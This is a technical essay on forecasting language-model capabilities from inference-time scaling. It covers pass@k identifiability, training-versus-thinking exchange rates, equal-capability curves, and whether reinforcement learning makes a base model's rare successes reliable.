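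Testing more problems does not make up for having few attempts per problem. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each problem and solves 5% of them. If it has a 5% chance of solving each problem, its pass@10 is about 40%, but if it always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the others, its pass@10 is still 5%. One attempt per problem cannot distinguish these cases, however many problems are tested, because the expected score is 5% in both.

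Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. With n attempts per problem, an evaluator can learn the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, but when k is larger than n, pass@k also depends on the averages of higher powers. So except in some special cases, a range of pass@k values fits the data equally well, no matter how many problems the test contains.

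They calculated these ranges for four of the sets of attempts that Brown and colleagues published. The table shows their failure rates converted into scores at 1,000 attempts.

| Test and Llama 3 model | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts | Score from 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems), 8B | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% | 93.3% |
| MATH, 70B | 92.5–100.0% | 96.8–96.9% | 96.9% |
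| GSM8K (school mathematics), 70B | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests (programming), 70B | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

Singh and Singh emphasize the ratio between the highest and lowest possible failure rates, which is over 2,600 for the larger model on MATH and only 1.5 on CodeContests. For someone forecasting a score, the ranking is nearly reversed, because the range of possible scores is less than eight points wide on MATH and 27 points wide on CodeContests.

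With 64 attempts the ranges become very narrow, but the calculation assumes an unlimited supply of similar problems, so it leaves out the noise from testing only a hundred or so. Singh and Singh also give a cruder bound that includes this noise. With 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, it typically puts the smaller model's MATH score at 1,000 attempts between 58% and 100%. That bound uses only the number of unsolved problems, so a better method could narrow it.

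The beta-distribution forecast, also checked with 64 attempts and without the noise, came within about four points of the reference score on all four tests. On GSM8K, however, it underestimated the remaining failures about 200-fold. Nearly all of those failures came from one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth distribution fitted to the easy problems did not allow for one this hard. The forecast still predicted the score well enough, but it would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know how soon the last problem would be solved.

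The hardest problem in a test may be faulty. Brown and colleagues found a GSM8K problem whose official answer was wrong, and the larger Llama model never matched that answer in 10,000 attempts. It therefore makes sense to inspect the unsolved problems by hand before fitting a ceiling to the curve.

### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

A related method extends the trend across prompts instead of across attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a few hundred prompts to predict how likely the worst of many thousands would be to produce a harmful answer. They estimated this probability for each tested prompt, kept the ten highest, and fitted a straight line relating a transformed version of these probabilities to the logarithm of how rare they were. They then extended the line to rarer prompts.

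The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. For specified harmful outputs, they were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted all the prompts, not just the extreme ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on the same measure.

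These results suggest that the extreme cases contain useful information about even rarer ones. But in the main experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one exact output directly from the model's token probabilities, so they could measure probabilities far too small to show up in samples. Capability forecasters usually can't do this. A correct proof, for example, can be written in countless ways, so an evaluator normally has to sample attempts and count the successes.

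### Choosing an answer without a verifier

All the pass@k forecasts above assume that someone can recognize a correct answer. Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters by having the smaller Llama model answer MATH problems many times, then selecting among its answers by voting, by a learned scoring model, and by voting weighted by that model's scores. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

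Voting accuracy levels off once the model's most common answer to each problem is clear, which usually takes no more than a hundred attempts. The voting curve should therefore be much easier to extend than the pass@k curve, but attempts beyond that point improve accuracy very little.

A better selector could raise this ceiling. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct GSM8K answers and found over 90% of them sound, so a careful checker could use the reasoning to help identify correct answers. The scoring model they used dates from 2024, and newer ones may not plateau at the same point.

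Even a verifier that rarely makes mistakes can cause trouble at large budgets. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then correct with probability

p ÷ [p + f × (1 − p)].

If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer has about a 92% chance of being correct on a problem the model solves in 10% of attempts, but only a 9% chance on one it solves in 0.1% of attempts. More attempts don't improve these odds, because accepted wrong answers increase in proportion to accepted correct ones. The verifier therefore has to be most accurate on the problems that only a large budget can solve. Software tests are often not accurate enough. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in one software benchmark had tests that gave inconsistent results on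 the same solution.

### Long runs and serial thinking

The pass@k formula also applies only when each attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which a model learns from earlier attempts. In a serial run, the chance of success in the next hour can rise because the model has found a useful intermediate result, or fall because it has committed to a bad idea.

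The formula can be too pessimistic. In the AISI hacking test The Last Ones, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an evaluator capped every run at 10 million, no run would fully succeed, and the formula would give a score of zero for any number of such runs, even though a single longer run could succeed.

Serial gains can also run out sooner than the formula implies. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many submissions a model needed within one run to get 90% of its total improvement over its first answer. It needed only three on FrontierMath and HealthBench, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Terminal-Bench it needed 14 without feedback and five with it. Independent attempts at problems of widely varying difficulty would normally keep adding successes for much longer.

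No single serial curve fits all models, either. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several ways of using a thinking budget and found that none was best everywhere. The relationship between the length and quality of reasoning depended on the type of model and the difficulty of the problem. Performance did keep rising with the budget under the best method for each type of model, so a forecaster may need to predict a change of method as well as a larger budget.

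Different processes can produce curves of the same shape. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes reasoning as a random search through a network of skills, and this theory also yields scores that rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computation. A straight line could therefore come from long chains of reasoning or from independent attempts at problems of varied difficulty, and it could stop being straight at a different budget in each case.

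These difficulties are greatest for very long runs. A three-month run may involve activities that hardly occur in ten hours, such as running a series of experiments or working from summaries of earlier summaries. Three months is about 200 times as long as ten hours, and Jones and colleagues extrapolated about as far, but their larger sets contained more prompts of the same kind.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per hour of making a mistake from which it never recovers. About 90% of ten-hour runs would avoid such a mistake, so it would barely affect the score, but almost every three-month run would make one. An agent that can notice and repair mistakes that would otherwise be permanent might do well on the long run, but it would have few chances to show this in a ten-hour test. A long run could also go better than the short ones suggest if the agent builds tools or proves intermediate results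 that it can reuse later.

None of these studies compares a forecast made from runs of hours with the outcome of a run lasting months. Runs of a day and then a week would be useful intermediate checks, because a forecaster could predict each result from shorter runs and test the prediction before paying for a longer run.

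## Converting extra thinking into a newer model

An extended curve still describes only today's model. To predict a successor, a forecaster has to convert the extra thinking into whatever the next round of training will bring. The simplest conversion is the horizontal shift described earlier:

New(x) = Old(r × x),

where Old(x) and New(x) are the two models' scores at budget x, and r is the exchange rate.

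### A worked example

Suppose the predecessor scores 20 + 15 × log₁₀(x ÷ 10,000) percent with x tokens, and the forecaster believes that r is 10. The forecaster then predicts that the successor will score 35% with 10,000 tokens, because the predecessor scores 35% with 100,000. Suppose the successor actually scores 25 + 20 × log₁₀(x ÷ 10,000) percent.

| Budget, tokens | Predecessor | Forecast | Successor | Correct exchange rate |
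|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 35% | 25% | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 35% | 50% | 45% | 4.6 |
| 1 million | 50% | 65% | 65% | 10 |
| 10 million | 65% | 80% | 85% | 22 |

The forecast is ten points too high at the smallest budget and five points too low at the largest. It is exactly right at 1 million tokens, so someone who checked only that budget would think the method had worked. The errors arise because the exchange rate, shown in the last column, roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in budget. The predecessor would need about 215 million tokens to match the successor's score at 10 million.

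While both curves are straight, a shift to the left looks the same as a shift upwards, because an exchange rate of 10 adds 15 points at every budget. The two shifts differ where the older curve levels off, because only the upward shift raises the ceiling.

The forecaster also needs a value for r before the successor exists. One option is to measure the rate between two past releases and assume that the next release will bring a similar one. The other is to work from training. If ten times as much training is worth 10ᵉ times as much thinking, then T times as much training gives

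r = Tᵉ.

### Rates from board games and early language models

The first careful measurements came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Andy Jones trained versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero also searches ahead before each move, so Jones could vary training and search separately. More of one could make up for less of the other, according to a simple relationship. Jones had thought computation spent on search was much less valuable than computation spent on training, and was surprised that search could so easily replace training. Jones's explanation was that a search only has to improve play in one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

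Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended the Hex experiments in 2023 and compared them with other ways of trading training for thinking. Their report, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, gives these rough rates for models of GPT-4's time:

| Kind of task | Saving in training | Extra thinking needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10× | 10–100× |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | about 100× | 100–1,000× |
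| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap failures | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

Villalobos and Atkinson expected the first row not to hold for tasks that depend on specific facts, and they had seen the third only in programming and formal mathematics. Each row also limits how much training extra thinking can replace. On an ordinary language task, a user can make up for a tenfold shortfall in training, but probably not a thousandfold one. Within those limits, they already saw a use in forecasting, since safety researchers could use more thinking to anticipate what would later become available at scale.

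The Hex results show that one rate does not apply everywhere. Among weak players, ten times the training was worth about 40 times the search. Among strong players, Epoch AI's figures imply that it was worth only about five times the search. Near perfect play, only more search helped, because training alone could not take a player all the way there. A forecaster who measured the rate on weak players would have expected too much from training strong ones.

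Snell, Lee and colleagues argued in 2024 that extra thinking, if well allocated, can improve a language model more than extra parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that doubling the training and halving the thinking always leaves performance unchanged. This sets e at 1, so a hundred times the training is equivalent to a hundred times the thinking. If e is 1.5, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for most language tasks, the same increase in training is equivalent to a thousand times the thinking.

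### Ord's estimate for reasoning models

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated a rate for reasoning models. Developers first train these models to predict text, then put them through a much smaller stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. Ord compared the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, one for reinforcement learning and one for thinking, and judged that each chart's unlabelled budget axis covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and more reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%.

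The second line is about half as steep, so it takes twice as many tenfold increases to gain the same number of points. This makes e about a half in the formula above. Ten times the reinforcement learning gains about as many points as three times the thinking, and 10,000 times the reinforcement learning gains about as many as a hundred times the thinking.

Ord checked this rule against later models. According to Ord, o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a software test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The second comparison is weaker evidence for the rule, because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, and Ord inferred another tenfold increase from the fit. The measured factor of three is still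 useful as a conversion rate between the two releases, whatever caused it.

Training costs will partly determine whether later releases bring the same rate. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training. In Ord's illustration, raising it from 1% to 10% of the cost of the first stage increases the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought the cheap increases were nearly over. A developer could still get a high exchange rate from better methods or a better base model, but a forecaster couldn't infer that rate from the o1 charts.

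Brown guessed that cost would drop ten- to hundredfold per release, which is much faster than Ord's rate. A 10,000-fold drop would take two to four releases by Brown's guess and about eight at Ord's rate. Brown had a very hard mathematical result in mind, though, while Ord compared scores on tests that the older models already did fairly well on. Both could be right if exchange rates are higher for harder tasks, but then no single rate would describe the whole curve.

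### Equal-capability curves

MIRI's August 2026 analysis, by its fellow Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, uses equal-capability curves. Each curve joins the combinations of training and thinking that reach the same score. The data are sparse, but the curves look roughly L-shaped. More thinking can make up for less training near the corner of the L, but not along either arm, where adding more of one without more of the other no longer raises the score.

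Models in one band of training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about ten times as much compute needed 111,300. The analysis lists this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The gap was about a factor of ten on a test of reasoning over long documents.

These rates count tokens, but a bigger model uses more computation per token. If a developer increases model size and training data in equal proportion, ten times the training compute makes the model about 3.2 times as large. A 14-fold saving in tokens is then only a four- to fivefold saving in computation. Developers have been making models smaller than that rule implies, so the real saving in computation is probably between 4-fold and 14-fold. Epoch AI's rates are already in computation, so the two analyses agree less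 closely than MIRI's comparison suggests.

### What public comparisons mix together

A new release may differ from its predecessor in its base model, its reinforcement learning and the software that evaluators run it in. The test settings often change too. In their survey of published results, McFadyen and colleagues note that evaluators tested xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath in July 2025 with a cap of 100,000 tokens, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November with a cap of 1 million. If a model gains 15 points from each tenfold increase in budget, the higher cap alone adds 15 points. Someone who overlooked the change would infer an exchange rate of 10 even if the two models were identical.

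Such errors are hard to correct because many sources leave out the necessary details. Of the 61 sources in the survey, 28 didn't report how many answers a model could submit per run, and 34 didn't report how many runs it got per task.

A forecaster can measure the rate between two past releases without knowing why the newer model is better, provided the test settings match. But to expect the same rate next time, the forecaster has to believe that the causes of the improvement will recur. A larger base model, for example, could account for most of one release's gain and none of the next one's.

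MIRI's equal-capability curves have a related problem. They average the top-scoring models in each band of training and thinking, so neighbouring points can come from different developers' models. A model that uses many tokens may also differ from one that uses few in ways unrelated to its token budget.

A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model received nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every thinking budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. MIRI suggests this may be because some problems are easy enough for the smaller model to score well without further scaling. Each curve has only three data points, for low, medium and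 high effort, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Even so, a single exchange rate would be hard to fit to both benchmarks.

### When one exchange rate is enough

According to METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics, the condition for a pure shift is that the relative costs of different scores are the same for every model. If reaching 80% costs a hundred times as much as reaching 40% with the older model, the same must be true with the newer one. The exchange rate would then be the same at every score and would be enough on its own to compare the two models.

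METR sees some reason to doubt that the condition holds. New models may help most at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. Those scores have no exchange rate, because no amount of extra thinking would get the older model to them.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this more directly by dividing the progress between generations into three parts:

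- Reach: the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
- Efficiency: the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
- Reliability: the share of its runs that succeed on such a task.

For each part, they regressed the result on the model's release date and the task's difficulty. From their coefficients, the table gives the estimated change between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty. Those models were released about ten months apart, or a year apart for the hacking exercises.

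| Benchmark | Reach, points | Tokens per solved task | Reliability, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
| Hacking exercises | +49 | 4.0 times fewer | +22 |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | 1.5 times fewer | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | 2.0 times fewer | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | 1.2 times fewer | +10 |

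McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from reach and reliability. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, and this might make the token savings look smaller than they are. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve. The savings were still modest, about 2.5-fold on the hacking exercises and 1.3- to 1.6-fold on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. FrontierMath had too few such tasks for the check.

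### What greater reach can and cannot tell a forecaster

A newer model can show greater reach even when the only change is a horizontal shift. Suppose a task takes the older model 40 million tokens, and the evaluator stops every run at 10 million. With an exchange rate of 10, the newer model solves the task in 4 million. The evaluator records a gain in reach, although the newer model only needs fewer tokens to do what the older one could already do. Reliability can rise for the same reason, if more of the newer model's runs finish before the cap.

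The size of the gains is more informative. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used about 1.6 times fewer tokens than the oldest. If that exchange rate held for the whole benchmark, the newest model would score the same at the 10-million-token cap as the oldest would with 16 million tokens. Scores near the cap rose by about nine points per tenfold increase in budget, so the extra 6 million tokens would add about two points, but reach rose by 25 points. The exchange rate may well be higher for hard tasks than for easy ones, which would close the gap, but then no single rate would fit the whole benchmark.

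Plateaus are a better test, because a pure shift can't raise the score at which a model levels off. If the older model has truly levelled off at 40% and the newer one reaches 60%, no value of r makes the older model match the newer one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. This pattern was somewhat weaker without oracle feedback.

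This evidence is limited because the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. Most failed runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, so Opus 4 or GPT-5 might have got further if run another way. The early plateaus are stronger evidence against a pure shift than the gains in reach are, but they don't rule one out.

A second test is where the curve levels off. If a curve moves left by a factor of ten, it should also level off at a budget ten times smaller. On most of its benchmarks, MIRI finds instead that the budget at which models score highest has generally grown over time. This is consistent with newer models being able to benefit from more thinking, though evaluators may also have tested newer models at larger budgets.

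### Whether the curves are getting steeper

In the worked example, the forecast failed because the successor's curve was steeper. Evidence on whether newer models generally have steeper curves is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues measured the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, from the point where a model's score passed 5% to the point where it levelled off or hit the cap. This slope clearly rose with release date on the hacking exercises, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, but showed little or no trend on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. On all six benchmarks, newer models tended to pass 5% at smaller budgets, as they would under a horizontal shift.

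Two of the three clear trends, those on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, rest on six models each. On both benchmarks, the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 pairs. If release order had nothing to do with slope, a result at least that strong would occur on each benchmark about 7% of the time. The trend on the hacking exercises is more convincing because it covers ten models and slope followed release order almost perfectly.

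A pure shift can also make an S-shaped curve look steeper when the cap is fixed. If the older model is still in the slow start of its curve at the cap, and the newer model has reached the steep middle, the newer model has a higher average slope even though the full curves have the same shape. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to run the older model at budgets well above the cap.

MIRI reports no consistent change in slope over time across its benchmarks. It measured points per extra token, while McFadyen and colleagues measured points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the two results don't directly conflict. When scores follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis, the gain per tenfold increase is constant but the gain per extra token falls.

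The comparison also depends on how the older model uses its extra budget. In the AISI tests, splitting a fixed budget among ten separate runs tended to help newer models less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. Giving the older model more attempts may therefore produce a different exchange rate from letting it work for longer, so a forecaster should say which was measured.

### Redwood and Ord on the releases of 2025

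Similar questions came up in an exchange between Ord and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* starts from the fact that longer tasks take more work. A person who needs twice as long for a task is paid twice as much, so an AI that uses twice as many tokens on it hasn't become more expensive relative to the person.

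The post therefore plots the length of task a model can complete half the time against the money spent, on logarithmic axes. Human workers form a straight line on this graph. Redwood Research expects a model's curve to run roughly parallel to that line for short tasks, then flatten as the model reaches the limit of its ability. A better model's curve would be somewhat further to the left and flatten later.

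Redwood Research suspected that the models released in 2025 had mostly improved by completing longer tasks at the same small fraction of human cost, rather than by making it worthwhile to spend a much larger fraction. The second kind of improvement can't go on for long once AI costs as much as a person. Redwood allowed for exceptions, such as some of the advances behind the gold-medal results at the mathematics Olympiad. The graphs in its post used invented data to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence for it.

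Ord replied with METR's measurements of actual models. On short tasks, some curves looked much steeper than the human line. By Ord's rough reading, task length grew as the fifth power of spending or faster, so doubling the spending allowed tasks at least 32 times as long. The curves of OpenAI's models crossed one another, so each model was cheaper than the others at some task lengths and more expensive at others. The exception was o1-preview, which later models beat at every length.

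A rising curve shifted to the left lies above the original at every budget, so two curves that cross can't be horizontal shifts of each other. However, Redwood Research's author replied that METR's curves came from cutting long runs short, which can make a model look weaker than it is at small budgets. GPT-5, for example, seemed to leave essential steps until late in a run. Behavior like this could produce both the steep slopes and the crossings. Testing each model separately at each budget, and telling it the budget in advance, would show how much of the pattern is real.

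A reader of the post suggested a simpler check, comparing how fast costs and task lengths grow. If task length doubles every four months and the cost per task doubles every three months, cost relative to a human worker doubles each year. This comparison would show whether AI is losing its price advantage, but not whether a newer model's curve has the same shape as an older one's.

Redwood Research also pictures more than a pure shift, with the newer model's curve moving slightly left and flattening later. The exchange rate is then small on short tasks and very large on tasks where the older model's curve has already flattened. A forecaster who measured the rate on short tasks would underestimate what the newer model could do with a large budget.

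### A model in which training steepens the curve

Levi's simplified model, which the discussion of pass@k mentioned briefly, gives one reason why a curve might get steeper and then stop. A simple predictor learns from N training examples, and the problems vary in difficulty. After training, the predictor gets k independent attempts at each problem, and a perfect verifier recognizes any success. For large k, the share of problems that it fails is approximately

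failure(k) = A × k⁻ᵝ + B × k⁻ᵞ.

The first term comes from problems that are inherently hard, and training can't change its exponent, β. The second comes from problems that look hard only because the predictor hasn't learned enough. More training data raises that term's exponent, γ, so these failures disappear faster as k grows. The term with the smaller exponent dominates at large k, so training makes the curve steeper until γ passes β, after which the steepness stops changing.

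Suppose an older model fails a share 0.8 × k^(−1/4) of problems, and a newer one fails 0.8 × k^(−1/2).

| Failure rate | Attempts, older model | Attempts, newer model | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| 10% | 4,096 | 64 | 64 |

The models do equally well with one attempt, so comparing their pass@1 scores would show no progress. The exchange rate then quadruples each time the failure rate halves.

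Levi finds that after the exponent stops changing, further training can still lower the failure rate by a constant factor. On a power-law curve, this is equivalent to a horizontal shift to the left. For example, if the exponent is 1/2 and training halves the failure rate at every k, the exchange rate is 4 at every k. In this model, a constant exchange rate is therefore a good assumption for well-trained models but a bad one for undertrained models.

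Levi checked the predictions on two small sets of real data. One used photographs whose labels people disagreed about. In the other, a small language model learned school mathematics from up to 6,309 solutions written by a larger model. In both cases the curve steepened with more training data and then stopped steepening. Levi conjectures that large language models behave the same way but doesn't test this. The theory also covers only independent attempts, and Levi notes that a stronger kind of model might make a task effectively easier, which would move the limit.

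### Letting the exchange rate vary

A forecaster who suspects that the curve is getting steeper can let the exchange rate change with the budget:

r(x) = r₀ × (x ÷ x₀)ᵍ,

where r₀ is the rate at a reference budget x₀, and g sets how fast the rate grows. When g is zero, this is the ordinary horizontal shift. In the first worked example, r₀ = 10 at 1 million tokens and g = 1/3 give the successor's score exactly at every budget.

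Estimating the extra parameter, g, requires measuring the rate between two past releases at two or more budgets, and running the older model far beyond the largest of them. For example, measuring a rate of 22 at 10 million tokens takes a run of more than 200 million tokens. The forecaster must also assume that g will be about the same for the next release, which is little better than a guess when there are only a few generations to compare.

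Even if the rate varies, the formula can't predict a score that the older model wouldn't reach with any amount of thinking. When the older model's scores have levelled off, their ceiling is better treated as a minimum for what the newer model will score with a large thinking budget.

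## Whether training makes rare successes reliable

An exchange rate shows how much less thinking a newer model needs than an older one, but not why. The main proposed explanation is that developers train models on their own successes. When today's model finds a solution only once in a hundred attempts, or only after hours of work, developers can train a later model on it, and that model may then produce it routinely.

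### Learning from a group of attempts

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers repeats four steps:

1. The model makes a group of independent attempts at each problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made 16 per question, according to Brown.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a score of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. With one success in 16, the average is 1/16, so the success ends up with +15/16 and each failure with −1/16.
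4. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens in attempts with positive scores become more likely and those in attempts with negative scores become less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed. A common refinement, which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, also use, is to drop both kinds of group. So the model can't start learning from a hard problem until at least one attempt succeeds, and the chance of that is given by the pass@k formula:

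| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 160 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.6% | 5% |

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a success to learn from. At a 0.01% success rate the chance is 0.16%, so the model would learn from only about 16 of 10,000 such problems. Going through the training problems ten times gives 160 attempts at each, and success rates may rise along the way because practice on some problems helps with others.

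A model's pass@16 on its training problems is the share of them that yield at least one success in a single pass of 16 attempts per problem. Pass@k at a moderate k might forecast the pass@1 of a further-trained model because it measures the share of problems on which training has a success to reinforce.

Training with larger groups of attempts per problem should make rarer successes usable. Liu and colleagues tested this on ProRL, a small model that researchers at NVIDIA had trained for 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem. Its scores had stopped improving by then, and another 134 hours of the same training raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. Training with 512 attempts per problem instead raised the score to 62.9 in 123 hours. The result fits the expectation, but the gain is small for groups 32 times as large.

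Some developers deliberately avoid training on tasks that the model rarely solves. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports limiting a compact model's agent training to tasks with short runs and relatively high pass@8, because these gave more stable training and larger gains than harder tasks.

Training can also shorten successful runs, which matters when today's model succeeds slowly rather than rarely. In *KARL* (2026), training a search agent cut its average run from 51 steps to 36 on questions that the original model already answered correctly in all 16 attempts, even though those questions weren't used in training.

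### Training on the results of long thinking

The other route is distillation, which means training one model on text that another has written. A developer can run today's model with a large thinking budget, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to write them directly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

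Distillation can use much rarer successes. If the success rate is 0.01%, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, and the developer needs to run that search only once. A group of 16 attempts would almost never include a solution.

Both methods are hard to apply to the million-dollar results Brown has in mind. A group of 16 such runs on a single problem would cost $16 million. A developer could distil the one run that succeeded, but a successor that reproduces a proof from its training data may have memorized it. For the forecast to be useful, the successor has to do well on other problems of similar difficulty. The skill must therefore carry over from cheaper practice problems or a handful of expensive examples, and we can't tell from the arithmetic above whether it will.

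### How well pass@k predicts the result of training

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested the forecast directly in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned many variants of a Llama model and a Mistral model on different collections of worked solutions, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The variants' ranking by pass@64 before reinforcement learning closely matched their final ranking by pass@1, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). Their ranking by pass@1 before reinforcement learning predicted the final ranking less well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.78.

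This is good evidence that rare successes help predict later reliability. But a forecaster needs more, because the variants shared a base model and went through the same reinforcement learning. To predict actual scores, Kang and colleagues first had to fit a line to the results of half the variants, and someone forecasting an unreleased successor has no such results.

Predicting which problems will improve is harder. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared 18 training runs on two small base models, using problems that the base model solved in up to about 10% of attempts. The base model's success rate on a problem correlated only weakly with how much that problem improved (0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other). Independent runs on the same base model largely improved the same problems, so the improvements weren't random. An existing trained version of the same base model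 predicted them better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34.

So pass@k may give a fair idea of how far a total score can rise without showing which rare successes will become reliable. This seriously limits its use for forecasting performance on a particular task.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Training may do no more than make rare successes more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

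In another of their experiments, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. To check whether the base models were just guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind one base model's correct answers to the hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one chain of reasoning was sound. They concluded that training "sharpens" a model, so that it more often finds solutions it could already reach, but doesn't teach it new ones.

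*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of them at least once within 64 attempts. This is a small-scale example of the preview claim, although the successes weren't very rare, as the untrained model's pass@1 on these problems was already 23.5%.

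Sharpening also doesn't raise pass@1 all the way to the base model's pass@k. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, every trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Using the base model's pass@256 to forecast pass@1 after training would have been far too optimistic.

Training may make a model lose solutions because the probabilities of its answers have to add up to one. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that when an update makes the sampled correct answers more likely, it can make unsampled correct answers less likely. In their simulations, these losses disappeared when the group of sampled answers was very large.

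### Gains beyond the base model's reach

ProRL was an early counterexample. Its developers reported that long training let it solve puzzles on which its starting model did poorly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested two versions of it in *The Invisible Leash?*, using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

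In some cases that looked like new ability, training had only made the starting model's rare successes more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both the starting model and the trained model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led the starting model by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but trailed it by 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other kinds of puzzle, however, an earlier version of ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

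Luck affects these counts. If both models have a 1 in 4,096 chance of solving a question per attempt, and each gets 4,096 attempts, there is a 47% chance that exactly one solves it. The question would then count as a gain or a loss even though both models were equally likely to solve it. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain why losses were more than three times as common.

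The leg-counting result is also a problem for the horizontal shift. One attempt by the trained model matches many by the older one, but by 1,024 attempts the exchange rate has fallen below 1. In the steepening curves discussed earlier, the exchange rate instead grew with the budget.

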